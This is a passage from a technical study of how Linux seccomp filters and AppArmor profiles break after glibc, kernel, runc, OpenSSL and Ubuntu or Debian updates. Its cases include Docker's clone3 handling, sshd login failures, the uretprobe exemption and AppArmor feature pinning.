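A learned profile needs the same care. If a recording under glibc 2.34 contains clone3 and the administrator permits it, the program may create any namespace that the kernel allows it to. Profiles that keep only the names of calls, like those of Wan and colleagues, already placed no such restriction on clone. But a profile that limits clone's flags loses that limit once somebody accepts clone3 from the log. An administrator who wants to keep the limit has to write a rule by hand, because it can't be learned from a recording.

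Disabling clone3 in glibc would have meant that users didn't have to wait for a Docker fix. Weimer hesitated because glibc was about to support Intel's protection against hijacked return addresses, which might need clone3. He dropped the idea once the fault appeared to lie in Docker's profile. Ubuntu's developers reconsidered it that autumn, shortly before a release. They had tried newer versions of runc and an early form of the Docker patch without success, the version that worked included more than 1,800 lines of other changes, and Podman, another container tool, needed its own repair. One developer called a glibc without clone3 the least bad choice, while another preferred to repair Docker in all supported releases. With so little time left, I find the first view reasonable, because one patch to glibc would have covered every container tool at once and done little harm as long as nothing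 needed clone3.

Szabolcs Nagy, a developer at the chip designer Arm, objected to runc's rule itself. He thought a filter should return ENOSYS unless somebody had asked for a different error, and he predicted random breakage whenever a user added an unrelated newer call. Sarai (2021) agreed that he would have designed it that way from scratch, but existing profiles relied on EPERM. Docker's profile refuses clone for certain flags, and if it returned ENOSYS instead, a program would behave as if the kernel had no clone at all.

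Nagy then suggested a fixed cutoff, with EPERM for unlisted calls numbered below 403 and ENOSYS for the rest, so that adding a permission would no longer move the cutoff. Sarai preferred this to his own rule but couldn't easily build it, according to the thread under Weimer's mail. runc can only add instructions in front of the finished filter it gets from libseccomp, and a fixed cutoff would require rewriting the returns inside that filter. Sarai had also tried making ENOSYS the default and generating an EPERM rule for each forbidden combination of flags, but n flags took 2ⁿ rules, or 128 for seven flags. His long-term plan was for each profile to include the kernel version it was written for, which would require libseccomp to keep a record of when each call was introduced.

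### Unknown calls in 2026

The check from 2021 is still in use. Debian's package of runc 1.3.3 contains tests for it in *enosys_linux_test.go*, and runc's *Changelog* lists fixes for two architectures. On s390x, used in IBM mainframes, system calls that the kernel doesn't know can arrive at the filter as number 0. Because 0 is always below M, the filter returned EPERM for these calls until a fix in 2022. On ppc64le, a version of IBM's Power architecture, Docker passed runc an empty list of architectures, and runc generated no check until 2024.

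M still depends on libseccomp as well. Version 2.6.0, from January 2025, covers the system calls up to Linux 6.13, and official runc 1.3 builds have used it since version 1.3.5 in March 2026. That same month, Kolyshkin (2026) noted that a new runc test requiring libseccomp 2.6.0 ran only on Fedora 43 and had to be skipped on CentOS 10 and Ubuntu 24.04. A distribution's own runc package can therefore compute a lower M than the official build from the same profile.

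Profile authors can avoid the guess by naming the default error in the profile, which the container specification now allows. FreeIPA, a project for managing user accounts, did this for its test containers in October 2021. Levin, in *seccomp profile*, changed the default from EPERM to ENOSYS so that programs could detect missing calls. ENOSYS also seems the better default for a learned profile, because the profile contains no deliberate exclusions that need EPERM. The exceptions are calls for which a program has no fallback.

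The wrong error kept causing failures for years after the repair. Fedora 36 patched GLib because close_range failed with EPERM on older hosts. Fedora 37 dropped the patch, presumably because hosts should have been updated by then, and the failure returned on GitHub's machines. A commit linked from *seccomp filter should return ENOSYS for unknown syscalls* got around it by running the container in privileged mode, which removes far more protection than allowing close_range would have. In 2020, Weimer had also predicted the same problem for a planned call that became fchmodat2. In 2024, tar in Alpine Linux 3.20 began to use that call and failed on hosts with an older Docker.

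The best-documented breakages of 2025 and 2026 came from updates on the host, not from new glibc releases. In November 2025, runc's developers fixed several security holes, and the fixed version called openat2 inside the new container, where the filter was already active. In the Docker forum thread *Unable to start container process* (2025), an administrator reported that containers no longer started and gave an error ending in "function not implemented". This is the message for ENOSYS, which the filter probably returned because openat2's system call number (437) was higher than any in the profile. glibc's developers had asked for filters to return this error, but runc had no older method to fall back on that its developers considered safe.

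The administrator first suspected that morning's Docker update, then an update of the package containerd.io two weeks earlier, and finally the profile. It was a custom file, /etc/docker/seccomp.json, that didn't belong to any installed package, so no update had ever added a call to it. The containers started again when Docker used a newer profile from another package. Learned profiles are usually also custom files that package updates don't maintain. Changes in runc can also break them, as the hello-world recording showed.

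In the spring of 2026, an update to Docker's filter broke programs that hadn't changed. Version 29.4.2 tried to keep containers from reaching the kernel flaw CVE-2026-31431 by forbidding one type of socket (Docker, 2026). The filter can read the type in the socket call, but an older call, socketcall, passes it through memory, where the filter can't read it, just as it can't read the flags of clone3. Docker's developers therefore blocked socketcall altogether, assuming that only very old programs still needed it. But older versions of glibc on 32-bit x86 use it for every socket operation, as do all 32-bit x86 programs written in Go, so those programs lost their network connections.

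Version 29.4.3 permitted socketcall again. The filter still forbids that type of socket in the socket call, and Docker's developers added the same prohibition to their AppArmor profile and to an SELinux policy module. Both systems check the type when the kernel creates the socket, whichever call the program used. Hosts with neither system remain vulnerable through socketcall until their kernel is patched. Docker's developers could not reuse their clone3 solution, which made glibc fall back to an older call that the filter could check, because socketcall is already the older call.

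## Processes killed after an update: OpenSSL under sshd, and uretprobe

In most of the container failures, the program received an error and kept running, so a different error number was enough to make the fallback work. Some filters instead have the kernel kill the process at the first unlisted call, using a signal called SIGSYS, so no library code can run a fallback. OpenSSH, the standard software for logging in to a Linux machine over a network, has such a filter. In October 2019, that filter kept people from logging in after a security update to a different package.

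### Locked out by OpenSSL 1.1.1d

OpenSSH's server, sshd, starts an unprivileged child process for each connection. Until the user has logged in, the child handles data from the network, while a more privileged parent checks the password. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the network code therefore controls only the child, and a seccomp filter limits what the child can do. OpenSSH's developers write the filter by hand. It permits the system calls on its list, returns the error EACCES ("permission denied") for a few others, such as open, and kills the child if it makes any other call.

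sshd gets much of its cryptography from the library OpenSSL. Debian released OpenSSL 1.1.1d as a security update, under the advisory number DSA 4539-1. On 7 October, Bonaccorso (2019), in *[SECURITY] [DSA 4539-2] openssh regression update*, announced that sshd rejected connections with the new library on kernels older than 3.19. The kernels in Debian's two current releases were newer, so the problem threatened only Debian 10 systems that ran on an older kernel. Debian repaired it in the OpenSSH package, version 7.9p1-10+deb10u1, and left OpenSSL as it was.

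The advisory attributed the failure to "sandboxing features" that old kernels lack, but one reader found nothing in OpenSSL's list of changes that fitted. Kaduk (2019), in *debian openssh issue with openssl 1.1.1d*, explained to him that on some kernels and in some configurations, OpenSSL uses a block of shared memory to tell other processes that the kernel's random number source is ready. OpenSSL looks up the block with shmget, attaches it with shmat and detaches it with shmdt, none of which sshd's filter listed.

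A debugging session by Bernhard (2019), in *Bug#946242*, shows how little it took to break a login. He ran 32-bit Debian 10 on a 3.16 kernel in a virtual machine, with a second SSH server installed so that he could still get in:

1. sshd starts a process for the new connection. OpenSSL looks up a one-byte block of shared memory and attaches it. No filter is active yet.
2. This process starts the unprivileged child, which inherits the attached memory and activates the filter.
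3. The user types the correct password, and sshd logs that it accepted it.
4. The child has finished its work and exits. OpenSSL's clean-up code tries to detach the memory.
5. The kernel kills the child for the attempt. The parent sees that a signal ended its child, and it abandons the login.

The fatal call was housekeeping, since the kernel detaches a process's shared memory at exit anyway.

The 3.19 limit doesn't hold for every build. brunni (2019), in *[Bug 3085] New* upgraded OpenSSL from 1.0.2p to 1.1.1d and recompiled OpenSSH 8.1 on a 4.9 kernel. The child process then died as soon as the seccomp filter was active, before any password prompt. brunni could connect again after rebuilding OpenSSH with a sandbox based on resource limits, which is much less restrictive than seccomp.

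OpenSSH's own fix was already a month old by then. Miller (2019), in *[Bug 3085] seccomp issue after upgrading openssl*, referred brunni to a change that Lonnie Abelbeck had written on 1 October. It makes shmget, shmat and shmdt return an error. The child still gets no shared memory, which an attacker might have used to reach other processes, but OpenSSL can do without it. The developers therefore restored logins without permitting any of the three calls, although the new version of OpenSSL had legitimate reasons to make them.

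Debian's correction missed some machines. Two months later, users of 32-bit x86 still saw sshd accept a password and then drop the connection, which is why Bernhard was debugging it. In *Bug#946242*, Watson (2020) found the cause in January with Ian Jackson, who had just run into the same failure. On several architectures, including 32-bit x86 and PowerPC, glibc sends shmget, shmat and shmdt through a single older system call named ipc, whose first argument is a number that selects the operation. The filter had new rules for the three functions but none for ipc. The call number in Bernhard's kernel log is 117, which is ipc.

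Watson proposed one more rule, which returns the error EACCES for the ipc system call. That call also handles semaphores and message queues, two other ways for processes to communicate, so attempts to use those now also fail with an error instead of getting the process killed.

### A rule that the compiler left out

Three years later, sshd's filter killed an sshd child process for making a system call that the source code did permit. Traditionally, 32-bit systems store the time in a 32-bit number, which overflows in 2038. Linux 5.1 therefore added system calls with 64-bit times, including clock_gettime64, which reads a clock. glibc tries the new call first and falls back to the old clock_gettime if the new one fails with ENOSYS.

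Lacky (2022), in *[Bug 3430] New*, ran OpenSSH 8.9 with glibc 2.34 on a 32-bit ARM device with a 4.14 kernel. In his trace, one sshd process without a filter calls clock_gettime64, gets ENOSYS, and successfully falls back to clock_gettime. The kernel kills the child process, which has the filter active, when it calls clock_gettime64. The old kernel would have returned ENOSYS, but the filter runs before the kernel looks up the call.

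Darren Tucker, an OpenSSH developer, was puzzled at first, because sshd had contained a rule for clock_gettime64 since about version 8.6. But the rule depends on the kernel headers, files that give the compiler the number of each system call. Lacky's headers predated Linux 5.1 and didn't define clock_gettime64, so the compiler skipped the rule. glibc has its own table of numbers and made the call anyway. Tucker pointed out that the same sshd would also fail on a newer kernel, because its filter would still lack the rule. An outdated libseccomp had caused a similar gap in Docker's filter when it couldn't translate the name faccessat2.

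Tucker blamed Buildroot, the system Lacky had used to build his software, for combining a new glibc with old headers, and saw nothing that OpenSSH could do differently. He was right about the mismatch, but OpenSSH could have returned ENOSYS for unlisted calls, and glibc would then have fallen back in the child as it did elsewhere in sshd. Lacky listed workarounds, which were to build OpenSSH or the kernel without seccomp, or to remove the new call from glibc. In October 2024, another user hit the failure with glibc 2.35, patched the filter by hand and suspected a bug in glibc.

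Failures of this kind continue. Gary Miller's *✘Bad system call* (October 2025) discusses one in the time server ntpsec. "Bad system call" is the message for a process killed by SIGSYS. The call was clone3, which the C library makes, rather than ntpsec's own code.

### A system call that the kernel inserts

sshd and ntpsec at least contained the fatal call, in their libraries. With uretprobe, the kernel put the call into programs that had never contained it.

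A tracing tool can use a uretprobe to have the kernel report each time a function in another program returns, and with what value. When the function starts, the kernel replaces the return address on the program's stack with the address of a short piece of code called the trampoline. Until 2024, the trampoline held a breakpoint instruction, which passed control to the kernel. The kernel then reported the return to the tracing tool and sent the program back to the original return address. Seccomp filters check only system calls, so they did not affect the breakpoint.

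In June 2024, Olsa's *uprobe* replaced the breakpoint with a new system call, also named uretprobe, because the call was faster. In his tests, return probes ran 14% to 31% faster on an Intel processor and 7% to 10% faster on an AMD processor. The kernel accepts the call only from the trampoline and kills any process that makes it from elsewhere.

The change shipped in Linux 6.11. In January 2025, Eyal Birger reported that programs in Docker containers crashed when traced on a new kernel. The programs, their libraries, Docker and the tracing tool had not changed.

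His test program reproduces the fault without Docker. It installs a filter that permits only write and exit_group and returns EPERM (error number 1) for everything else, then calls a function that prints a word and returns 1. Docker's filter probably returned EPERM too, though nobody in the thread measured it. Sarai expected ENOSYS because of runc's rule for calls newer than the profile, but uretprobe is number 335 on x86-64, well below faccessat2 (439), which Docker's profile had permitted for years.

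Neither error number would have prevented the crash. Jiri Olsa's mail under Sarai's contains the trampoline's code, and it works like this in the test program:

1. The function returns, with its result, 1, in the processor register rax. The processor jumps to the trampoline.
2. The trampoline saves rax and two other registers on the stack and makes the uretprobe system call.
3. The kernel informs the tracing tool and overwrites the saved 1 with the function's original return address.
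4. The trampoline restores the other two registers and executes a return instruction, which jumps to the address on top of the stack.

When the filter blocks the call, the kernel skips the third step. The saved 1 stays on the stack, the processor jumps to address 1, and the program crashes because it has no code there. Nothing checks the error number in rax.

### No safe way to try the call

The obvious fix was to add a fallback, as glibc does, and use the old breakpoint if the call failed. Masami Hiramatsu suggested reserving ENOSYS to signal failure. But Olsa and Oleg Nesterov pointed out that uretprobe passes back whatever the traced function returned, which may be the number for ENOSYS.

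Olsa tried another way to detect a blocked call. His trial patch set a spare register to 1 before the call, and the kernel set it to 0 if it carried out the call. If the register was still 1 afterward, the trampoline executed a breakpoint. This worked with filters that return an error, although the longer trampoline no longer fit in the memory slot reserved for it. Birger then changed his test filter to kill, and the kernel killed the program again. In the replies to Sarai's email, Nesterov concluded that it wasn't safe even to try the call if a filter might block it. Seccomp's original strict mode, which permits only four calls, also kills a process that tries any other call.

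Nesterov pointed out that the kernel can't reliably decide whether to keep the breakpoint by checking for a filter first, because a function may install a filter itself. The kernel has to prepare the trampoline when the function starts, before that filter exists.

### Who should have changed what

Birger (2025), in *[PATCH] seccomp*, proposed on 16 January that seccomp allow uretprobe regardless of the filter. Kees Cook, who maintains seccomp, at first refused. He replied that seccomp was behaving correctly and that Docker should fix its profile. He argued that seccomp exists to keep policy outside the kernel, and that a process might have reason to block uretprobe. Another developer added that blocking it might one day serve as a crude defence against a newly found flaw.

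Cook also thought the profile was easy to fix because it is a text file. Birger answered that libseccomp had to add the new name and users had to install a new version of Docker. In the earlier thread, Birger had already objected that software doesn't normally need an upgrade to run on a newer Linux kernel. Andrii Nakryiko, who had suggested the faster call, saw no fundamental breakage and thought outdated filters should be updated. systemd had already added uretprobe to its list.

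Shmulik Ladkani's objection, under Sarai's mail, is the most relevant to learned profiles. hello-world doesn't contain the uretprobe call, but it makes the call once somebody traces it. An administrator would have to know the kernel's internals to foresee this. Even an exhaustive recording of hello-world would have missed uretprobe unless a tracing tool was attached. A program's legitimate behaviour, B(v), therefore also depends on what other programs do to it. An LWN reader, mb (2025), made the related point in *Protocol ossification* that people expect to revise a filter when the application changes, but here the application had not changed.

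On 20 January, Cook favoured withdrawing the new system call. A week later he agreed to let it through seccomp, though he still called it Docker's problem. He changed his mind because seccomp had never been able to block return probes while they used breakpoints, so letting the call through took away no control that anyone had before. That comparison with the old kernel seems right, and it answers his earlier worry about processes that want to block uretprobe.

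The exemption must apply only to 64-bit calls, because on 32-bit x86 uretprobe's number belongs to an unrelated call. Cook asked for tests with filters that allow by default, block by default, explicitly permit uretprobe and explicitly forbid it. He added that the complications showed why he disliked "having policy baked into seccomp". Torvalds merged the result for Linux 6.14 in February 2025. Cook's accompanying note calls it a work-around and leaves open a later change. Ubuntu's developers were preparing it for an existing release within days, as Bader (2025), in *[SRU][O][PATCH 1/1] seccomp*, shows. The problem also received a number in the public catalogue of security flaws, and NVD's *CVE-2025-21834 Detail* reproduces the reasoning of Birger's patch.

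Jann Horn, reviewing the third version, was uneasy because people use seccomp to build processes that can do almost nothing, and not even the call that returns from a signal handler had an exemption. He also found a gap in uretprobe's check. In a process without probes, the kernel compared the caller's position with a meaningless address near the bottom of memory, so a call from code at that address would have passed the check. Other safeguards normally prevent a program from putting code there, and a later check would have stopped the call. *uprobes/x86* (Olsa, 2025) closed the gap in March.

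As glettieri (2025) observed in *Hard disagree*, an attacker who controls a traced program can still jump into the trampoline and make a call that passes the check. The attacker can then reach any bug in the kernel's handling of uretprobe. With the old trampoline, the same attacker could have jumped to the breakpoint, which led to much the same kernel code, so the exemption adds little risk.

In January, Nakryiko had predicted the same trouble for a planned call named uprobe, which replaces the breakpoint at other probed places in a program. In August 2025, the developers accepted Olsa's exemption for this call too, covering both filters and strict mode. The following month they changed what uprobe does when called from the wrong place. According to Olsa, it now returns an error instead of ending the process, which lets programs find out whether the kernel supports the call.

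### Killing against returning an error

Returning an error and killing the process both block the forbidden call. After an error, an attacker who controls the process can try other calls and keep using everything the profile permits, whereas killing the process ends the attack at the first forbidden call. Killing also protects against programs that ignore errors. For example, a program might try to give up administrator rights, fail, and keep running with them because it didn't check for the error.

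Killing a process can also make the cause easier to find. One line of Bernhard's kernel log contained the program, the signal and the system call number, whereas Ubuntu's developers needed a trace to connect a message about missing GnuPG to faccessat2.

The security gain for sshd is smaller than it looks because the server starts a new child for every connection, so an attacker whose child has died can reconnect and try something else. A legitimate user can reconnect too, but the new child makes the same unlisted call and dies.

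The table compares the responses in the cases above. Only some of the combinations occurred; the rest follow from how the code works.

| Unlisted call | Filter kills | Filter returns EPERM or EACCES | Filter returns ENOSYS |
|---|---|---|---|
| shmdt, as the login child exits | login fails | login succeeds | login succeeds |
| clock_gettime64, on an old kernel | login fails | glibc reports an error and doesn't fall back | glibc uses clock_gettime |
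| uretprobe, trampoline of 2024 | program dies | program crashes | program crashes |
| uretprobe, Olsa's trial patch | program dies | breakpoint takes over | breakpoint takes over |

ENOSYS does at least as well as the alternatives in every row. smcv (2025) argued for returning it as a general rule in *Surely default-deny should fail the syscall with ENOSYS?*, but allowed that uretprobe was an odder case. In the discussion under mb's comment, a reader called fw judged that containers returning ENOSYS had turned out more reliable than web browser sandboxes. Browsers load many system libraries whose calls keep changing. Users rarely notice the resulting failures, but only because distributions such as Fedora catch them early and hold back the change until the browsers are ready.

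As fw also mentioned, the fallback a program uses after ENOSYS may be slower, or may bring back flaws that the newer call fixed, as when a program uses /dev/urandom instead of getrandom.

Killing a process for an unlisted call is hard to justify under a learned profile, because such a call is poor evidence of an attack once an update has changed the program's libraries. Killing makes more sense for calls that someone has examined and considers dangerous whichever program makes them, such as loading code into the kernel. sshd's filter can make this distinction, because it has a separate group of calls that it refuses without killing the process. But it kills by default, so users' logins failed before the developers added shmget to that group.

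Repeated failures can also lead developers to remove a program's filter. According to nix (2025), in *Effects on systemd service units*, the developers of the name server BIND removed theirs because unexpected system calls kept hanging the server, sometimes so early that the machine didn't finish booting. The only core-service filter nix knew of that had neither caused a disaster nor been removed was OpenSSH's.

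## AppArmor regressions in Ubuntu and Debian

AppArmor checks file paths rather than system call numbers, so glibc's switch from open to openat would not have broken an AppArmor profile. A profile can break when a program starts to use a new path or helper, when the profile package changes the rules, or when the kernel begins to check operations that it used to ignore. AppArmor also compiles every profile before loading it, and an update can leave an outdated compiled copy in use.

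It isn't always obvious which of these has happened. After a burst of new denials in July 2024, a maintainer wrote "Unsure what changed" in Launchpad's *AppArmor denied errors for ubuntu_pro_apt_news profile*.

Ubuntu and Debian maintain the profiles in most of these cases, so one fix reaches every user. An administrator with a learned profile would get the same denials but have to fix the profile alone.

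### A program that called a new helper

FUSE lets ordinary programs provide file systems, and its tool fusermount3 mounts and unmounts them. In FUSE 3.17, fusermount3 tried to run /usr/bin/mount. Ubuntu's profile for fusermount3 allowed neither this nor the setuid privilege, which lets a process change its user ID. Kernel records from 11 June 2025 in Launchpad's *autopkgtests failing with fuse3 3.17* show both denials.

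At that point the new version was in the staging area for Ubuntu 25.10, held back by failing automatic tests. Georgia Garcia's first repair, which Launchpad dates to 13 June, used "ix" rules to let fusermount3 run mount and umount. Under these rules, mount and umount run with fusermount3's profile, so that profile also has to allow whatever they do. A month later, a user's log in Launchpad (2025) showed umount, confined by that profile, failing to open the lock file /run/mount/utab.lock.

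More people noticed in October, when Ubuntu released version 25.10 and users could not install Flatpaks, which are desktop programs that bring their own libraries and run in a sandbox. OMG! Ubuntu (2025) reported the error as "could not unmount revokefs-fuse filesystem" and attributed it to missing privileges in the fusermount3 profile. Ryan Lee's patch is dated 9 October, and Launchpad marked it as released on the 17th, four months after the first repair. A log may reveal only one missing rule at a time, because a program that stops at its first forbidden step never reaches the next one.

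Ubuntu 25.10 also introduced versions of the coreutils (echo, cat and similar commands) written in Rust. Ubuntu's *PSA/RFC* explains that /usr/bin/echo became a symbolic link to either the Rust version, /usr/lib/cargo/bin/coreutils/echo, or the older GNU version, gnuecho. AppArmor checks the link's target, so a profile that permits only /usr/bin/echo blocks the command even though the calling program hasn't changed.

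Ubuntu's developers looked for affected profiles before the release and added a variable, @{coreutil_dirs}, that covers the possible locations. They fixed the profile for cups-browsed, which finds network printers, on 22 September, according to Launchpad's *apparmor several profiles incompatible with new coreutils scheme* (2025), and the profile for libvirt a day later. The variable caused a small problem during one upgrade, when setting up cups-browsed produced a message that @{coreutil_dirs} was undefined, according to Launchpad.

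### runc inside another container

The November 2025 runc security update, which conflicted with an old seccomp profile in the Docker forum case, also conflicted with AppArmor. One of the flaws it fixed let an attacker redirect runc's writes to other files in /proc, where the kernel exposes its settings. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-52881* (2025) gives the publication date as 5 November.

On 8 November, c11umw (2025) reported that no Docker container would start after a routine update, not even hello-world. Docker was running inside an LXC container, which behaves much like a complete machine, on a server with Proxmox, a virtualization system based on Debian. The error was "permission denied" for ip_unprivileged_port_start, a setting that determines which network ports ordinary programs may use. The analysis by runc (2025) explains how an AppArmor rule for one directory came to block a file in another:

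1. runc needs to write to /proc/sys/net/ipv4/ip_unprivileged_port_start.
2. To prevent the attack, the new version doesn't use the /proc in the directory tree. It opens a private copy that isn't attached to the tree anywhere.
3. AppArmor needs a path to compare with its rules. For a file in an unattached copy, the kernel supplies only the part below the copy's root, which is /sys/net/ipv4/ip_unprivileged_port_start.
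4. LXC's profile forbids writing to anything in /sys whose name doesn't start with f, d or c. "net" starts with n, so AppArmor refuses.

The rule was written for the real /sys directory, which has different contents. The profile's rule for /proc/sys exempts names that start with k or n, so it would not have blocked the write under its true path. runc's developers call this a design flaw in AppArmor, because a file in any unattached file system can match a rule by accident. They seem right, and a rule could presumably also permit a file that its author never had in mind.

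runc could not work around the problem, so the container systems had to change their profiles. Incus, a relative of LXC, removed the /sys rules. Proxmox dropped the restrictions on both /proc and /sys for containers that may contain other containers. Grünbichler (2025), in *fix #7006*, argues that they protected little there, because such a container can mount its own copy of both directories anyway. His patch dates from 13 November, and users of the current Proxmox had it by the 17th. The patch for the older release, which c11umw used, followed on the 24th, more than two weeks after the report.

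In the meantime, some users kept the AppArmor profile in force by downgrading containerd.io, the package that contains runc. runc's developers warned against this because downgrading restores the flaw that lets an attacker bypass AppArmor.

### A new profile for unchanged programs

In July 2024, Ubuntu updated AppArmor in its 24.04 release to help third-party programs that Ubuntu's own security hardening had kept from running. The update left the applications unchanged and added a profile named bwrap-userns-restrict for Bubblewrap, the tool that builds Flatpak's sandbox.

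The password manager KeePassXC could no longer access its settings file, and the screenshot program ksnip could not save. According to Launchpad bug 2072811, the Flatpak versions of Steam, Telegram and Nextcloud also failed. OMG! Ubuntu noted that the same programs worked when installed in other formats.

A trace of Steam by Gabriel de Perthuis shows where AppArmor denied the "link" operation. Many programs save a file by creating a nameless temporary file, writing all the data to it, and then linking it to its final name, so that a crash can't leave half a file under that name. When Steam tried to link the file, AppArmor treated it as deleted and refused. Steam received the error "No such file or directory", which doesn't suggest a permissions problem.

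John Johansen, AppArmor's lead developer, first thought the profile should permit some of the links logged as denied. He suspected that two profiles were interacting. Bubblewrap starts the application with a second profile stacked on the first, and both have to permit each operation. This makes it hard to tell from a profile's text what a program may do.

A user named klo reported the fault on 12 July. By then, Ubuntu had released the update to 70% of machines. Robie Basak's package restoring the old policy is dated 14 July. Ubuntu normally tests such a package for at least seven days, but Basak waived this requirement and released it once a few users and developers had confirmed that it worked.

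Users who tried to revert the update themselves were less successful. One of them, bounty, installed the previous version of the AppArmor package and rebooted, but Flatpak programs still failed because the package manager had left the new profile in /etc/apparmor.d, where AppArmor continued to load it. Basak's package explicitly deleted the file, but users had to reboot for the fix to take effect. Basak could have unloaded the profile from the running system, but thought it dangerous to remove confinement from a program that a user might have confined for another reason.

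Reverting to the old policy also removed new profiles for four other programs, including the disk-image writer balenaEtcher, so the programs that the update had helped presumably stopped working again. For the next release, Garcia moved the Bubblewrap profile into a separate package that Ubuntu doesn't install by default.

### A kernel that checks more

A kernel update can also make an AppArmor profile deny more, even when neither the profile nor the program it confines has changed. AppArmor's parser compiles each profile into a form the kernel can use. In AppArmor 2, the parser by default looked up which kinds of operation the running kernel could check and compiled every profile for all of them. If a new kernel could check sockets, a profile with no socket rules would deny them, because profiles are allowlists.

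As before, let B(v) be the program's legitimate behaviour and L the permissions in its profile. Let C(k) be the operations that kernel k checks. The false denials are then (B(v) ∩ C(k)) − L. A kernel update that enlarges C(k) can cause new false denials even if B(v) and L don't change.

In October 2017, a test version of Linux 4.14 broke existing AppArmor profiles. *regression in 4.14-rc2 caused by apparmor* (Bottomley, 2017) reported that dnsmasq, which provides network name lookup, could not open a local socket on openSUSE and failed to start, leaving the machine without a working network. Debian and Ubuntu users filed related bugs. openSUSE's AppArmor maintainer had to adjust 40 profiles on his laptop alone.

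Johansen denied that this was a kernel regression. In his view, the kernel only offered a new check, and the distributions had configured their parsers to enforce every new check at once, which suits people who develop profiles but not ordinary users. Bottomley answered that something that had worked on the previous kernel no longer did. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, agreed with Bottomley in very strong terms and threatened to stop accepting AppArmor code. Torvalds withdrew the change about three weeks after the report, writing in the commit message, *Revert "apparmor"*, that the developers had "seemed to be in denial for several weeks".

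Johansen described the mechanism correctly, but his remedy depended on a setting that he said no distribution used by default. When dnsmasq failed, Bottomley had no good way to discover that setting. Torvalds's rule puts the work on the few people who change the kernel, who at least know what they changed.

### Pinning features and declaring an ABI

Johansen's remedy was feature pinning. The administrator gives the parser a file listing the checks that an older kernel supported, and the parser compiles profiles only for those checks. According to intrigeri, who maintained AppArmor in Debian, AppArmor then applies only the checks that are listed in the file and supported by the running kernel. If P is the pinned set, the false denials shrink to (B(v) ∩ C(k) ∩ P) − L.

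Debian (2017) planned to pin AppArmor to the features of Linux 4.12 or 4.13, update its profiles for 4.14, raise the pin, and repeat this for each later kernel. The pinned feature set didn't include mount checks, so the parser left out the profiles' mount rules, but a bug in Linux 4.14 made the kernel check mounts anyway. A user then reported to Debian that libvirt could no longer start virtual machines, even though its profile had a rule allowing every mount. Debian raised the pin to 4.14, and Torvalds (2018) merged a kernel fix in *Merge tag 'apparmor-pr-2018-01-07'*.

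A pin applies to every profile on the machine, so AppArmor 3 lets each profile declare the features it was written for, with a line such as `abi <abi/3.0>,` near the top. An ABI (application binary interface) here is a named list of the checks that AppArmor can perform. A declared ABI overrides the pin, so old pinned profiles can run beside newer ones. If the kernel lacks some of the listed checks, the parser drops or weakens the corresponding rules and, by default, does not fail. AppArmor's *Policy Feature ABI* gives failures after kernel upgrades as a reason for the design.

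The table shows what happens when a program opens a local socket that its profile has no rule for, on a kernel that can check sockets.

| How the parser treats the profile | Result | What a hijacked program can do |
|---|---|---|
| AppArmor 2, nothing pinned | denied | open no sockets |
| AppArmor 2, pinned to a kernel without socket checks | works | open any socket |
| AppArmor 3, no ABI declared, mainline kernel | works | open any socket |
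| AppArmor 3, ABI with socket checks declared | denied | open no sockets |
| the same, after the author adds a rule for local sockets | works | open local sockets only |

Old profiles that lack an ABI line keep working in AppArmor 3 only because the new check doesn't apply to them. Boltz's *AppArmor 3.x & Debian* compares leaving out the line to adding rules that permit all network connections, all local sockets and all messages over D-Bus, which desktop programs use to communicate. The file rules still apply. AppArmor 3 warns about the missing line, but an administrator can turn the warning off.

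Pinning also hides the information needed to repair a profile. According to AppArmor's documentation, which recommends pinning only shortly before a release, the kernel doesn't log violations of checks that the pin excludes. Tools such as *aa-logprof* can propose rules only for logged operations, so they can't relearn the rules that those checks would require.

Johansen restored the socket check only for profiles compiled for the new ABI, a change his commit message describes as a forced ABI break. The kernel's developers used the same approach for finer checks on local sockets in Linux 6.17, released in 2025.

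Even so, the combination of kernel and AppArmor version still matters. In *apparmor abi-feature pinning not working with Disco and Eoan kernels*, Ivanov found that the name server unbound didn't start when he combined Debian 10's AppArmor with an Ubuntu kernel, despite the pin. The opposite error occurred on Debian systems with Linux 6.17. The kernel reported that it could check D-Bus messages, but the rules had no effect, and an automatic test failed because the denial it expected never came (Debian's bug report puts the first failures in late October or early November 2025). This kind of failure is easy to miss without such a test, since programs keep working.

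Some denials after a kernel update come from faults in AppArmor itself. Johansen had prepared two versions of a fix for one such fault by May 2024, but Bonaccorso (2025), in *AppArmor breaks locking non-fs Unix sockets*, was still asking about the fix in June 2025.

### A stale compiled copy

Compiling profiles takes time, so AppArmor saves the result in a cache and reuses it at the next start. In 2015, this reuse caused a failure in Snappy, an early Ubuntu system for small devices. After an upgrade, a program could not create a directory, although the profile on disk was up to date.

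Launchpad's *apparmor cache not updated when apparmor.d rules change*, which is bug 1460152, traces the failure to a comparison of dates. The parser recompiled a profile only if its file was newer than the compiled copy. The following dates are invented:

1. Developers build a new system image on 10 May. It contains a changed profile with that date.
2. A device still running the old image starts on 20 May and saves a compiled copy of the old profile.
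3. The device installs the new image on 25 May and restarts.
4. The parser finds a profile from 10 May and a compiled copy from 20 May. It loads the copy, and the old rules stay in force.

Snappy's partition layout made this possible. Each device had two read-only partitions for system images, so that it could return to the old image if the new one failed, but only one writable partition. Both images used the same cache, which was on the writable partition.

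A running device could be repaired with one command that made the parser ignore the cache. For a permanent fix, the developers considered keeping a separate cache for each image or storing the profile's date in the compiled copy. They decided instead to delete the cache on every upgrade, which seemed less risky in a stable release. This added little delay, because Snappy had only three system profiles and precompiling them saved about 2.2 seconds on the first boot of a small test board.

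A stale cached profile can make a correct fix look wrong. In Snapcraft's *Cannot perform readlinkat() on 4.13.0-45*, reloading the profile stopped a denial on a desktop computer, but the denial returned after a restart. Deleting the cache files stopped it permanently. An administrator who had added the missing rule by hand might well have concluded that the rule was wrong and allowed more access.

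### Profiles that ship disabled

Debian stopped enforcing the AppArmor profile for the mail program Thunderbird by default after users reported a series of broken functions. Many more people had begun running Thunderbird under the profile in November 2017, after Debian's kernel packages started to recommend AppArmor. One user whose e-mail signature had disappeared said they were filing one last bug report before switching AppArmor off.

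intrigeri (2017) replied that nine days had shown Thunderbird to be too hard to confine. Debian's developers had fixed a number of bugs, but they could not fix the rest without making the policy "essentially useless". A mail program has to open attachments in other programs and read files from wherever its user keeps them. A profile wide enough for all of that would give a hijacked Thunderbird nearly everything the user has.

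Schoenert (2017) announced on 26 November that the Thunderbird package would ship with the profile disabled, and asked for help to improve the profile. Users could still enable it themselves. For everyone else, AppArmor no longer restricted Thunderbird, which ended the false denials.

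## SELinux regressions after package and kernel updates

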